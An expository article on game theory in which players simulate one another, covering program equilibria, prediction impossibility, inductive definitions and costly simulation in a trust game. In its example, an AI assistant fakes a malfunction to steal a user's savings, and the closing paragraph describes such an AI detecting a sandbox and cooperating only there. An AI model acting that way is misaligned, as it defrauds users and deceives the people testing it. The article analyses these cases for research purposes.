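# Simulating other players in games, and inductive definitions as a way to model it

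## What simulating another player means, and what an inductive definition is

In game theory, one player (the simulator) simulates another by running that player's decision procedure, or a faithful copy of it, to learn what the player will do. Most of the theory deals with games between programs or idealised computing machines, because anyone who has a program's text can run it and so simulate it exactly, while people can simulate one another only roughly.

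When each player's behaviour depends on what the other does, it can be hard to specify what the two of them will do. One way is to use an inductive definition, which lists some starting cases, gives rules for adding further cases, and excludes everything else. Several separate lines of work in logic and game theory have used inductive definitions to model such players.

### Games, best responses and the Prisoner's Dilemma

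In its simplest form, a two-player game has a set of actions for each player and a number, called the payoff, for each player under every pair of actions. The players choose without seeing each other's choice. A player may also use a mixed strategy, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the other. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

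The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give it the following payoffs, with the row player's number first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the column player cooperates with probability p. The row player then expects 3p from cooperating and 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1 from defecting. Defecting earns one point more whatever p is, so it is the best response to every strategy. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player 1, while mutual cooperation would give each 3.

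A player can find a best response in this game without knowing anything about its counterpart. In most games, the best response depends on what the counterpart does. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same action but disagree about which. If both play a, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1; if both play b, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2; if they choose different actions, both get 0. Both playing a and both playing b are equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses its preferred action with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of only 2/3.

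In the chapter *Computability Constraints in Games*, Rubinstein (1998) uses this game to argue that payoffs alone do not determine what a rational player should do. If the second player always goes for the highest payoff, the first player should give way and play b. If the second player goes for the highest payoff only against opponents it thinks are weak, the first player's choice depends on whether the second player thinks the first is weak.

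### Players as programs

In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), the economist Ken Binmore sought a theory of rational play that also covers opponents who reason differently from oneself, or badly. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, quote his comparison with a bridge expert who keeps losing and explains that his play would have won if the others had played correctly. Binmore suggested treating the players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and having them start the game by exchanging their Gödel numbers, which are whole numbers that each encode the complete text of a machine. The second part of the paper (1988) explores what modelling rational players as computing machines involves. LaVictoire and colleagues note that, even with this exchange, Binmore still regarded cooperation in the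 Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

Others also used the image of a player with his number on his forehead. Rubinstein uses "type" to mean a player's whole mode of behaviour, such as being nice to nice players and aggressive to the rest. He points out that a type cannot be just any table of responses to all other types, because there are always more such tables than there are types for them to cover. He therefore treats a type as an algorithm that receives the finite text of the opponent's algorithm and outputs an action.

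In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other players' programs as input and outputs an action. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a program game. Conitzer and Oesterheld stress that this setup lets the analyst use ordinary game theory to study the people who submit the programs, without having to say what it would mean for a program itself to be rational.

The simplest cooperative program equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma involves no prediction. Both players submit the program "cooperate if the opponent's text is identical to this one, otherwise defect", and each gets 3. A player who submits anything else meets defection and gets at most 1. The technical difficulty is that the program must recognise its own text without receiving it as input. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, solved this with a set of instructions followed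 by a quoted copy of the same instructions. The program checks that the opponent's text consists of that passage once without quotation marks and once with them. Howard printed a working version in BASIC, and learned just before publication that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in 1984. He also saw that if someone adds a few spaces to one line, the new program behaves in the same way, but it and the original will always defect against each other.

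### Simulating, forecasting and proving

A player can use a counterpart's program by comparing texts or by running it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes programs that check for identity, programs that search for a proof about the opponent, and programs that simulate the opponent.

Proving what a program will output can take far fewer steps than simulating it. If a program counts to a trillion and then outputs "cooperate", a simulator has to run the whole count, but someone reading the code can prove the outcome in a few lines. A proof may also exist when a simulation would never finish, and LaVictoire and colleagues design players that rely on this.

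Statistical forecasting predicts a player from its past behaviour, without using its code. It is therefore of little use when two strangers play a game only once, and it can fail even when data is plentiful. In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young show that in some games where players are unsure of each other's payoffs, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict their opponents even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. Part of the difficulty is that a player must act in the current round while trying to predict the next. A simulator avoids this difficulty because it runs the other player's procedure in private.

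Forecasting and proof overlap somewhat. Levine describes a procedure, logical induction, that assigns a probability to each unproved mathematical statement and revises these probabilities as proofs come in. A player could use it to estimate how likely the opponent's code is to cooperate before anyone has proved anything about that code.

### Information for one player, commitment for the other

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) formally models simulation by giving the first player in an ordinary game one extra action, "simulate". A player who takes it learns the other player's action and plays a best response to it, at a cost c. If the other player has chosen action b, the simulator receives its best payoff against b, minus c, and the simulated player receives the payoff from playing b against that response. The model leaves out threats, so the simulator never lowers its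 own payoff to punish the other player. This simplifies the analysis but limits where the results apply.

Simulation does two things in this model, and they can work against each other. First, it gives the simulator information. In matching pennies, each player lays down a coin, and one player wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Without simulation, both players do best by tossing their coins, and each wins half the time. A player who simulates the other wins every time, even if the other tosses, because the simulator learns which side came up and not just the odds.

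Simulation also gives the simulated player the power to commit, that is, to fix its choice so that the other player responds to it. If the first player in the Battle of the Sexes can simulate the second without giving up any payoff, the second can settle on b, its favourite, knowing that the first will see this and follow. The simulated player then gets 2 and the simulator gets 1, which are both more than they get in the mixed equilibrium. Ordinarily a player needs a visible first move or a binding contract to get the advantage of committing.

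In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither effect helps either player if the simulator plays a best response. The simulator defects whatever the simulation shows, and the simulated player, knowing this, defects too.

A different rule of response changes this, as Howard noticed. He imagined programs on fast computers that always have time to work out what a program on a slow computer will play against them, and that then play the same thing. Someone who writes a program for the slow computer and knows about this rule can expect 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Cooperating is now the better choice, even though defecting beats it against any fixed action. The simulator also gets 3, but it gives up the 4 it could have had by defecting against a player it has predicted will cooperate. So the simulated player's power to commit depends on what the simulator does with its prediction. In a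 program game, the simulator has a reason to stick to such a rule even after seeing the prediction, because the other side can read the rule.

### When each player simulates the other

Howard's example works because only one of the two programs is fast enough to simulate. Suppose instead that players A and B both follow the plan that he says looks easy at first glance, in which each player runs the opponent's program with their own program's text as input, sees what it does, and responds.

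A starts to run B on the text of A. B begins by running A on the text of B. That copy of A starts to run a copy of B, which starts to run a copy of A, and so on. Every run has to wait for the run inside it, so none of them ever chooses an action, no matter how fast the computer is.

Some rule has to stop the simulation from going on forever, and the choice of rule affects the outcome. Rubinstein gives each player a default action, which the player takes if its machine never finishes or outputs nonsense. He calls this assumption arbitrary and says the need for it shows how much the usual description of a game leaves out about how players deliberate.

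Howard considers a cap. A program simulates its opponent for N steps, defects if the opponent has not finished by then, and otherwise copies the opponent's action. Two such programs with the same N will defect, because each spends more than N steps on its own calculation and so each finds the other unfinished. A program with a larger cap can forecast one with a smaller cap, but what it forecasts is defection, and it defects in return. Changing the fallback to cooperation would fix this for programs of the same kind, but it would also invite exploitation by any program that idles for N steps and then defects. Caps do give rise to a hierarchy, in which every program has another above it that can forecast its moves. There is no program at the top. (A more promising repair, which Conitzer and Oesterheld describe, has each program cooperate without looking in a small random fraction of cases,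 so that the nest of simulations ends.)

### A player that no procedure can predict

The regress shows that trying to predict another program by running it can fail. Rubinstein asks whether a cleverer method might succeed, since each machine has the other's full text and need not run it from start to finish. No method succeeds against every opponent. The proof is a diagonal argument, a technique that goes back to Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets, and it has four steps.

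1. Suppose that some procedure P takes the text of any player, always finishes, and always correctly outputs the action, cooperate or defect, that the player will choose.
2. Write a player called Contrary, which begins by running P on Contrary's own text. It can get hold of that text by the same quoting trick that Howard used.
3. If P outputs "cooperate", Contrary defects. If P outputs "defect", Contrary cooperates.
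4. P always finishes, so Contrary does too, and its action is the opposite of the one that P gave. P is therefore wrong about Contrary, which contradicts the first step.

Any procedure for predicting players must then either give a wrong answer about some player or run forever on it. A procedure that works by simulation runs forever on Contrary, because it runs Contrary, which runs the procedure on Contrary, and the regress repeats. Rubinstein strengthens the result by letting the machine that escapes prediction read the predictor's text as input. A single machine then escapes every predictor, because whenever the predictor finishes, the machine finishes with a different output.

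Two players can still sometimes predict each other. For each prediction procedure, the argument produces one opponent that the procedure fails to predict, but it doesn't show that the procedure fails against any others. A program that just outputs "defect" is easy to predict, and so are many more complicated ones. Rubinstein constructs a machine that correctly reproduces any opponent's reply to that machine, provided the opponent gives one.

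The harm the awkward opponents do depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they do none to a player who only wants a best response, because defecting is always best. In the Battle of the Sexes, with b as the default action for both players, Rubinstein's reproducing machine plays a best response against every opponent. It matches the action of any opponent that finishes. If the opponent never finishes, neither does the machine, so both play b by default. The same construction works in any two-player game whose default actions form a Nash equilibrium.

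His counterexample is a game in which they do not. The first player has actions a, b and c, with payoffs of 3, 1 and 0 if the second player chooses a, and 1, 0 and 2 if the second player chooses b. The best response to a is therefore a, the best response to b is c, and b is never best. Both players have b as their default. The second player can use a machine that runs the first player's machine and answers a with b and c with a. If the first machine outputs a, the second player chooses b, and the best response is c. If it outputs c, the second player chooses a, and the best response is a. If it never finishes, the first player plays the default b, which is never best. So no machine for the first player gives a best response to this opponent.

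Canning (1992) similarly found that rational play is possible on limited domains but not in general. Two players whose algorithms are common knowledge can act rationally if they play only a suitable class of solvable games, against opponents who also use rational algorithms. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is possible on many other domains, but each needs its own algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

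Rubinstein doubts that these impossibility results matter much for the study of limited rationality, and thinks that simple limits on time, memory and observation matter more. That seems right for most games, but it is less clear for games of pure conflict. In matching pennies, for example, the player who wins when the coins differ has good reason to submit something like Contrary.

### Inductive definitions and fixed points

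The puzzles so far concern circular procedures. Logicians have long dealt with circular definitions, and a small example from outside game theory shows how.

Suppose six people pass on news. Ann tells Ben, and Ben tells Cara. Dev and Eli tell each other. Fay tells Ann, but nobody tells Fay. An inductive definition of who can hear news that starts with Ann has one starting case and one rule: Ann is reachable, and if someone is reachable, so is everyone that person tells. Ann, Ben and Cara are therefore reachable, and Fay is not. Dev would be reachable if Eli were, and Eli would be if Dev were, but applying the rule from Ann never reaches either of them, so neither is reachable.

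The rules correspond to an operator, a function that takes a set of people and returns the set that the rules yield from it. Here the operator returns Ann and everyone whom some member of the given set tells. It returns Ann alone when applied to the empty set. Applying it repeatedly from there gives Ann and Ben, then Ann, Ben and Cara, and then the same three people every time. A set that the operator leaves unchanged, like this last one, is a fixed point.

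The operator has a second fixed point. If we apply it to the set of Ann, Ben, Cara, Dev and Eli, it returns the same five people, because Dev and Eli can now tell each other. The set of three is the least fixed point, which admits as few people as the rules allow, and the set of five is the greatest, which admits as many as possible. We can find the greatest by applying the operator to all six people, which removes only Fay, since nobody tells her. The two fixed points differ only over people who support each other in a circle, and an inductive definition leaves such people out.

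Denecker, Bogaerts and Vennekens (2018), in *A Logical Study of Some Common Principles of Inductive Definition*, treat reachability in a network as a model case. Mathematicians describe the set that an inductive definition picks out either as the result of starting from nothing and applying the rules until nothing new appears, or as the smallest set closed under the rules, meaning a set to which the rules can add nothing. A theorem of Alfred Tarski guarantees that the two descriptions agree when the operator is monotone, meaning that adding members to its input set never removes any from its output set. The order in which the rules are applied doesn't matter either.

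When rules contain the word "not", there may be no smallest set closed under them. Denecker and colleagues give the example of defining the even numbers by saying that 0 is even, and that n + 1 is even if n is not. The set 0, 2, 4 and so on is closed under these rules, but so is the set 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on. Neither contains a smaller closed set, so there is no smallest one. The definition still works if we start at 0 and decide whether each number is even before moving to the next. For this reason, Denecker and colleagues consider the step-by-step construction more basic than the description in terms of a smallest closed set. Contrary's rule, to cooperate if the prediction is not "cooperate", also contains a "not", but it has no such order to follow because the prediction is about Contrary's own action.

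### Mutual copying

Suppose two players, A and B, play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each cooperates if it finds that the other cooperates, and defects otherwise.

If both players cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. In either case each player does what the other does, so only the mixed outcomes break the rules. Rubinstein objects to the principle "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C" because it does not single out an action when the opponent follows it too, and because it is not an algorithm. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge tried in 2011 to solve for fixed points of strategies that depend on each other's output. LaVictoire and colleagues report that this approach also fails to single out an action, because many interesting cases have several fixed points or none. For example, there is no fixed point when a player who copies is matched with a player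 who does the opposite.

A and B are related in the same way as Dev and Eli. If we read the two rules as an inductive definition of who cooperates, there is no starting case, so the least fixed point is the empty set and nobody cooperates. The greatest fixed point contains both players. The same players also satisfy the rules "A defects if B defects" and "B defects if A defects". If we read those as an inductive definition of who defects, the least fixed point is again empty, so both players cooperate. The description of the players doesn't determine which pair of rules to start from, so a formal logic needs some further principle to give a verdict.

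Running the programs does not help either. A runs B, which runs A, and so on, so neither finishes, and both players take whatever default action the game's designer specified.

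## Paying to simulate the other player in a trust game

When only one of two players can simulate the other, there is no regress. But simulation usually costs something, so it is unclear whether that player will choose to simulate, or whether either player will end up better off. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study this problem in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, starting with an example about a savings account.

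### The trust game

Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant that would manage the money. If Alice hands it over and Bobble has instructed the AI to cooperate, the arrangement earns $50,000, which the two split evenly. Bobble can also instruct the AI to defect, in which case it pretends to malfunction and takes all $150,000. Alice can also walk out, and then nobody gains or loses anything. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game is:

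| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice never trusts Bobble in equilibrium. If she trusted it with positive probability, Bobble's best response would be to defect every time, and then she would do better to walk out. So she walks out, and both players get 0.

Bobble can keep Alice away by defecting only some of the time. If it defects with probability q, she expects 25(1 − q) − 100q = 25 − 125q from trusting it. This is positive whenever q is below 1/5, so in every equilibrium Bobble defects at least a fifth of the time.

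### Adding the option to simulate

Bobble also wants to make a profit, so it gives Alice part of the AI's source code. For $7,000, she can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and find out whether it will cooperate. She trusts Bobble if the AI will cooperate and walks out otherwise.

Since Alice's response to each result is obvious, the whole procedure amounts to one more action for her, the "simulate" action described earlier. Adding it to any two-player game produces a simulation game. If u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs of the simulator and the simulated player, and br(b) is the simulator's best response to the action b, the payoffs from simulating (S) at a cost of c are:

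- u₁(S, b) = u₁(br(b), b) − c
- u₂(S, b) = u₂(br(b), b)

If several actions tie as best responses to b, the simulator follows a fixed rule for choosing among them, because the choice can matter to the other player. There are no such ties in the trust game, where the extra row at a cost of 7 is:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulate** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

In the equilibrium where Alice and Bobble do business, both randomise. They can't settle on Alice always simulating and Bobble always cooperating, because if Alice were sure of Bobble's cooperation, she would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly. Expecting that, Bobble would defect. Each player's probabilities have to leave the other indifferent between the actions it mixes.

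Blind trust gives Alice 25 − 125q, as before. Simulating gives her 25 when Bobble cooperates and nothing when it defects, minus the fee, which comes to 25(1 − q) − 7. The two are equal when 100q = 7, because simulating costs Alice 7 and saves her 100 whenever Bobble defects. Bobble therefore defects 7% of the time. If it defected less often, she would stop simulating, and if it defected somewhat more often, she would always simulate.

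Bobble gets 25 from cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. Defecting gets Bobble 150 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. If she simulates with probability s, Bobble expects 150(1 − s) from defecting, which equals 25 when s = 5/6. Alice therefore simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly otherwise.

Bobble's expected payoff is 25, the value of cooperating. Alice's is 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25. Both got 0 without simulation, so these payoffs are also their gains from simulation.

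Alice and Bobble together get 41.25 out of a possible 50. Simulation fees account for about 5.83 of the missing 8.75 (a fee of 7 in five cases out of six), and the remaining 2.92 comes from deals that Alice calls off after catching a defector. Successful thefts, which happen in about 1.2% of cases, move money from Alice to Bobble but don't reduce the total. Alice bears the whole shortfall, since Bobble gets exactly what it would get if both could rely on cooperation.

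The old outcome is still possible. If Alice expects Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time, the chance that Bobble will cooperate is too small to justify the simulation fee, so she walks out without paying it. Simulation makes cooperation possible, but the players still need some other reason to expect each other to cooperate.

### The value of information

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer generalise this reasoning by measuring how much a simulation is worth before the simulator pays for it. Let π₂(b) be the probability with which the simulated player chooses b. The value of information of simulation is

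VoI(π₂) = Σ_b π₂(b) · max_a u₁(a, b) − max_a Σ_b π₂(b) · u₁(a, b)

In the first term, the simulator sees each b and then picks the best action against it. In the second, it has to pick a single action knowing only the probabilities. The difference is never negative, because a simulator can always ignore what it learns.

The payoff from simulating is therefore the best payoff available without simulating, plus VoI(π₂), minus c. A player always simulates if the information is worth more than c, never simulates if it is worth less, and randomises between simulating and something else only if it is worth exactly c.

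In the trust game, the value of information first rises and then falls as q, the probability that Bobble defects, increases. When q is below 1/5, Alice trusts by default, and a simulation saves her 100 each time it catches a defector, so its value is 100q. When q is above 1/5, she walks out by default, and a simulation earns her 25 each time it reveals a cooperator, so its value is 25(1 − q). The value peaks at 20 when q = 1/5, so Alice will never buy a simulation that costs more than 20.

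### Changing the cost

The equilibria for every cost, as *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* gives them, are as follows. The payoffs follow from the probabilities.

| Cost c | Alice | Bobble | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Always simulates | Always cooperates | 25 − c, 25 |
| 0 to 20 | Simulates with probability 5/6, otherwise trusts | Defects with probability c/100 | 25 − 1.25c, 25 |
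| 0 to 20 | Walks out | Defects with probability at least 1 − c/25 | 0, 0 |
| Above 20 | Walks out | Defects with probability at least 1/5 | 0, 0 |

(At a cost of exactly 0 or 20, there are further equilibria in between.)

Surprisingly, Alice simulates just as often at a cost of 1 as at a cost of 19. Her probability of simulating has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on what Alice pays her programmer. The cost instead affects how often Bobble defects. Halving it from 14 to 7 halves Bobble's rate of defection from 14% to 7%, because cheaper simulation is worth buying even against a partner who defects less often. Alice would simulate less only if Bobble's gain from defecting changed. If a successful theft paid 50 instead of 150, she would only need to simulate half the time.

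The same pattern holds in every simulation game. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that equilibria can appear, disappear or change abruptly at only finitely many simulation costs, called breakpoints. Between neighbouring breakpoints, each equilibrium persists, with the simulator's probabilities fixed and the simulated player's changing linearly with c. The simulated player's payoff also stays constant. Bobble, for instance, would get the same payoff whether simulation costs 2 or 12, provided the players stay in the cooperative equilibrium.

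When the cost of simulating, c, is negative, the simulator is paid to simulate, and simulating is better for it than any other action. The simulated player then knows that the simulator will see its action, so it picks the action that gives it the highest payoff after the simulator responds. When c is larger than the gap between the simulator's highest possible payoff and the payoff it can guarantee itself, simulating is never worthwhile, and the players are back in the original game. In the trust game this gap is 25, but the simulator already stops simulating when c reaches 20.

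Bobble might consider paying Alice to run the simulation, since this would remove the bad equilibrium in which she walks out. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) doubt that this can fully work in practice, because Alice would always have a reason to put less than full effort into the analysis and keep some of the money.

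At intermediate costs, an equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium exactly when learning the other player's move is worth no more than c to the simulator. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, the simulator can already predict that move, so the equilibrium remains at every cost from zero up. This includes both equilibria of the Battle of the Sexes in which the players coordinate. In the mixed equilibrium, the simulator expects a payoff of 2/3, but simulating would let it match the other player every time and expect 4/3. The information is worth the difference, 2/3, so the mixed strategies are no longer an equilibrium if simulation costs less than that.

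Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example with many breakpoints, in which two people want to meet in Paris but have not agreed on a café. For any group of cafés, there is an equilibrium in which both people choose at random from that group. The value of information generally differs between groups, and each value produces a breakpoint, so the number of breakpoints grows exponentially with the number of cafés.

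### When both players gain

The trust game belongs to a larger class, generalised trust games, in which cheap simulation can help both players. Suppose the simulated player openly commits to a single action and the other player gives a best response. A game is a generalised trust game if every outcome of the best such commitment gives both players strictly more than any Nash equilibrium of the original game. In the trust game, Bobble's best commitment is to cooperate, which gives each player 25 instead of 0. The Prisoner's Dilemma does not qualify, because the best response to a commitment to cooperate is to defect.

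Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if simulation is cheap enough, a generalised trust game has an equilibrium with simulation that gives both players strictly more than any equilibrium of the original game. The theorem requires that the simulator's choice among equally good responses never affects the other player's payoff. The proof for the simplest case is as follows.

1. Let b be the simulated player's best commitment and let a be the best response to it. In the trust game, b is to cooperate and a is to trust.
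2. The pair (a, b) gives both players more than any equilibrium of the original game, so it cannot be an equilibrium itself. One player must gain by changing its action. That cannot be the simulator, because a is already a best response to b.
3. The simulated player must therefore have some action d that pays it more than b when the simulator plays a. For Bobble, this is defection.
4. If the simulator sees d and responds to it, the simulated player gets less than it would from b, because b is its best commitment. So d pays if it goes unseen and costs something if the simulator sees it.
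5. The simulator can therefore choose a probability of simulating that leaves the other player indifferent between b and d. The simulated player can choose d just often enough to make the information worth c.
6. As c falls towards zero, so does the probability of d, and the payoffs approach those of (a, b). Below some cost, both players are better off than in any original equilibrium.

If the simulated player has several equally good commitments with no shared best response, it randomises over all of them. Knowing which one it chose is therefore still valuable to the simulator, which always simulates as long as the cost is low.

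The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that the players will reach it. There may also be more than one good equilibrium. One variant of the trust game has two incompatible ways to cooperate, and Alice and Bobble both do very badly if they try different ones. Each way supports its own equilibrium with simulation, so the players still have to coordinate on one.

### Finding the equilibria

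Outside this class, someone who wants to know what simulation would do has to work out the equilibria, which can take very long in a large game. Cheap simulation makes the task much easier for games with generic payoffs, in which no payoffs coincide by accident. (If someone draws all the payoffs independently at random from between 0 and 1, the resulting game has the required properties with probability 1.)

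For such games, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that at any positive cost below the first breakpoint, the players either don't randomise at all or each mix exactly two actions. If the simulator mixes, it does so between simulating and a baseline action a. The simulated player mixes a baseline action b with one deviation d. Typically, d is the action with the highest ratio of what the simulated player gains if nobody looks to what it loses if somebody does:

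r = (u₂(a, d) − u₂(a, b)) / (u₂(a, b) − u₂(br(d), d))

The simulator then simulates with probability r/(1 + r). For Bobble, the ratio r is (150 − 25)/(25 − 0) = 5, so the probability is again 5/6. In some games the roles reverse and the simulated player deviates in the hope that the simulator will simulate, so each pair of baseline actions has at most two deviations to check. The number of pairs is at most the number of actions available to whichever player has fewer, and the total work grows in proportion to the size of the payoff table.

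The restriction to generic payoffs matters because coincidences are common in games with several moves. Even the trust game has one, since walking out leads to the same payoffs whatever Bobble has done. Once coincidences are allowed, one can embed any game in a simulation game of similar size, so that solving the simulation game also solves the original. It is also co-NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every original one. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no fast method can settle that question for all games.

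### Comparison with Stackelberg leadership

Simulation games are related to Stackelberg games, which economists have studied since Heinrich von Stackelberg's work of 1934. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees the commitment and responds. The simulated player resembles the leader, and the simulator resembles the follower. However, in a simulation game the follower pays for the leader's ability to commit, and the leader doesn't know whether the follower is simulating. If simulation is subsidized, the follower always simulates, and the two models coincide, provided that the leader can commit only to a single action.

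If Bobble were a Stackelberg leader, it would publicly commit to cooperating, and each player would get 25. When Alice has to pay 7 to simulate Bobble, Bobble still gets 25, but she gets 16.25.

Earlier results suggest that even a small cost would do more harm than this. In *Commitment and Observability in Games*, Bagwell (1995) found that slight noise in the follower's observation eliminates the leader's advantage. Morgan and Vardy (2013) similarly found that in many standard games, including models of firms that compete on price or quantity, a small cost of observation leads to the same payoffs as if the follower could not observe the leader at all.

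Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, explains that if the leader plays a single action in equilibrium, the follower already knows what it is and will not pay to confirm it. But a follower who doesn't look cannot react if the leader does something else, so the leader might as well be moving at the same time as the follower.

In the trust game, Bobble escapes this problem by defecting 7% of the time, which gives Alice a reason to look. Pelosse also finds that a leader can keep its advantage by randomising, in contests where the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy. Pelosse attributes the negative result for contests to the assumption that the follower sees either everything or nothing. That assumption does not explain the result in general, because Alice's simulation is also all or nothing and Bobble still keeps the power to commit,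 so the structure of the game matters too. Morgan and Vardy themselves find that the leader's advantage returns if players are less than fully rational, presumably because a leader who makes mistakes is worth checking.

Buying information about an opponent's plans is an older idea than the work on simulation. In *Games with Espionage*, Solan and Yariv let players buy noisy information about how their opponents have decided to respond. A player who knows that an opponent may be spying can use this to commit, so espionage, like simulation, can help its target.

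Philosophers study a similar case called Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it foresees that a person will take that box alone and leave a second box containing a small sum. The predictor follows a fixed rule and always makes its prediction. If Alice likewise always simulated Bobble before responding, Bobble would cooperate every time. Bobble defects in 7% of cases because Alice is also a player and would rather not pay the simulation fee.

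### When simulation makes the simulator worse off

Nobody forces the simulator to simulate, so one might think that having the option could never hurt it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer give a counterexample that they call the Commitment Game. The simulator chooses the row, and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player always prefers Left, which gives it 3 rather than 2 against Up and 1 rather than 0 against Down. The row player knows this and plays Down. The only equilibrium is therefore (Down, Left), which gives the row player 2 and the column player 1.

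Now suppose the row player always simulates the column player, at no cost. The row player responds to Left with Down, which gives the column player 1, and to Right with Up, which gives the column player 2. So the column player chooses Right. The row player's payoff falls from 2 to 1, and the column player's rises from 1 to 2.

When simulation is free, both outcomes are equilibria, but the one the simulator prefers is fragile. If there is any chance that the column player will choose Right by mistake, simulating becomes strictly better than playing Down. Once the simulator simulates, the column player wants to choose Right on purpose. With a subsidy, the simulator always simulates, so only the outcome that is worse for the simulator remains. The subsidy would have to be at least 1 to make up for this loss.

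With a small positive cost c, the simulator can still do worse than the 2 it would get if simulation were impossible. For any c below 2/3, there is an equilibrium in which the simulator simulates half the time and otherwise plays Up, while the column player chooses Left with probability c/2 and Right otherwise. The simulator's expected payoff is then 1 − c/2. In a second equilibrium, the simulator simulates half the time and otherwise plays Down, while the column player mostly chooses Left but sometimes chooses Right, hoping the simulator will see it. The simulator's expected payoff is then 2 − 2c. The equilibrium without simulation also still exists, but the players might not reach it.

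The simulator loses because it cannot commit to not looking at the other player's choice. If it could promise to play Down whatever the other player chose, it would get its payoff of 2 back. The model rules this out because Down is not a best response to Right.

In the Battle of the Sexes, subsidised simulation leaves only the equilibrium that the simulated player prefers. Not counting the subsidy, the simulator does worse there than in its own preferred equilibrium, but better than in the mixed one.

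### When simulation hurts the simulated player, or both

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the simulated player can never benefit from simulation. Suppose that without simulation the simulator expects v and the other player −v. Then, whatever simulation costs, the simulator gets at least v and the simulated player at most −v in every equilibrium. The simulator can secure v by not simulating. If it does simulate, its best response to the other player's action is also the response that hurts that player most, so the simulated player has nothing to gain.

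Suppose the simulated player picks a whole number from 1 to 10 and the simulator tries to guess it, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Without simulation, the simulator guesses correctly one time in ten and loses 0.8 on average. With free simulation, it wins 1 every time. Simulation doesn't increase the players' combined winnings, and if it has a price, each use reduces them by that amount.

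Simulation can also destroy a partnership that would have worked. In the Joint Project game, one person proposes a startup to another. If the second accepts, the business succeeds and each gets 100. The second person then puts their share in an account with a four-letter password, which the first can try to guess. If the guess is correct, the first person ends up with 200 and the second with −10, but if it is wrong, the first person goes to prison and gets −999.

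There are 456,976 possible passwords, so with a randomly chosen one nobody would risk a guess, and both people are happy to go ahead. If the first person can cheaply simulate the second, however, they can learn the password and take the money. The second person foresees this and turns down the project. Both lose the 100 that they would have earned, and both would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use. Bobble could cooperate only because Alice could look inside its program, but here cooperation requires that the partner cannot look. (A simulator that learned only the probability of each choice, and not the choice itself, would not learn the password.)

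Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer combine these two games into an example where both players do best when simulation has an intermediate cost. Alice first decides whether to deal with Bob. If she does, Bob chooses between the Joint Project and a guessing game with a stake of 150, which Alice will almost certainly lose unless she simulates him. Either player can refuse to play, which gives both 0.

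If simulation is impossible, Bob would choose the guessing game, so Alice refuses. If simulation is free, Alice would win the guessing game and also steal Bob's money in the Joint Project, so Bob refuses. If simulation costs 101, Alice would not pay for it just to steal from Bob, because stealing gains her only 100. Simulating Bob in the guessing game is worth much more to her, because she would win 150 instead of losing 150.

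Alice has to decide whether to simulate before she knows which game Bob has chosen, so the players again randomise. She simulates a quarter of the time. If we count Bob's payoff as 0 when she robs him, the Joint Project is worth three quarters of 100 to him, or 75. In the guessing game he wins 150 three times out of four and loses 150 otherwise, which also averages 75. Bob chooses the guessing game less than 1% of the time, and Alice gets nearly 100. Oddly, Bob would do better if the guessing game were riskier for him, because Alice could then deter him from choosing it by simulating less often, and so would rob him less often.

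### What the model assumes

These results rest on several strong assumptions, including that the simulator always plays a best response to what it sees. That assumption rules out both threats and Howard's copying rule.

The simulation also has to be accurate, because even modest errors could undo its benefit. Suppose that it has probability e of failing to detect a defecting AI. Even if Alice simulates every time, Bobble can then expect 150e from defecting. If e is above 1/6, this is more than the 25 from cooperating, so the cooperative equilibrium no longer exists, however little the simulation costs.

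Bobble's program must also be unable to detect that it is being simulated, or at least unable to act on that knowledge. Otherwise it could cooperate in the sandbox and steal the money in the real game. Every simulation would then show cooperation, so Alice would learn nothing from it and would walk out, as she would without simulation. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer expect this assumption to become harder to satisfy as AI agents become more capable and face more complicated situations, because a convincing sandbox will be harder to build.

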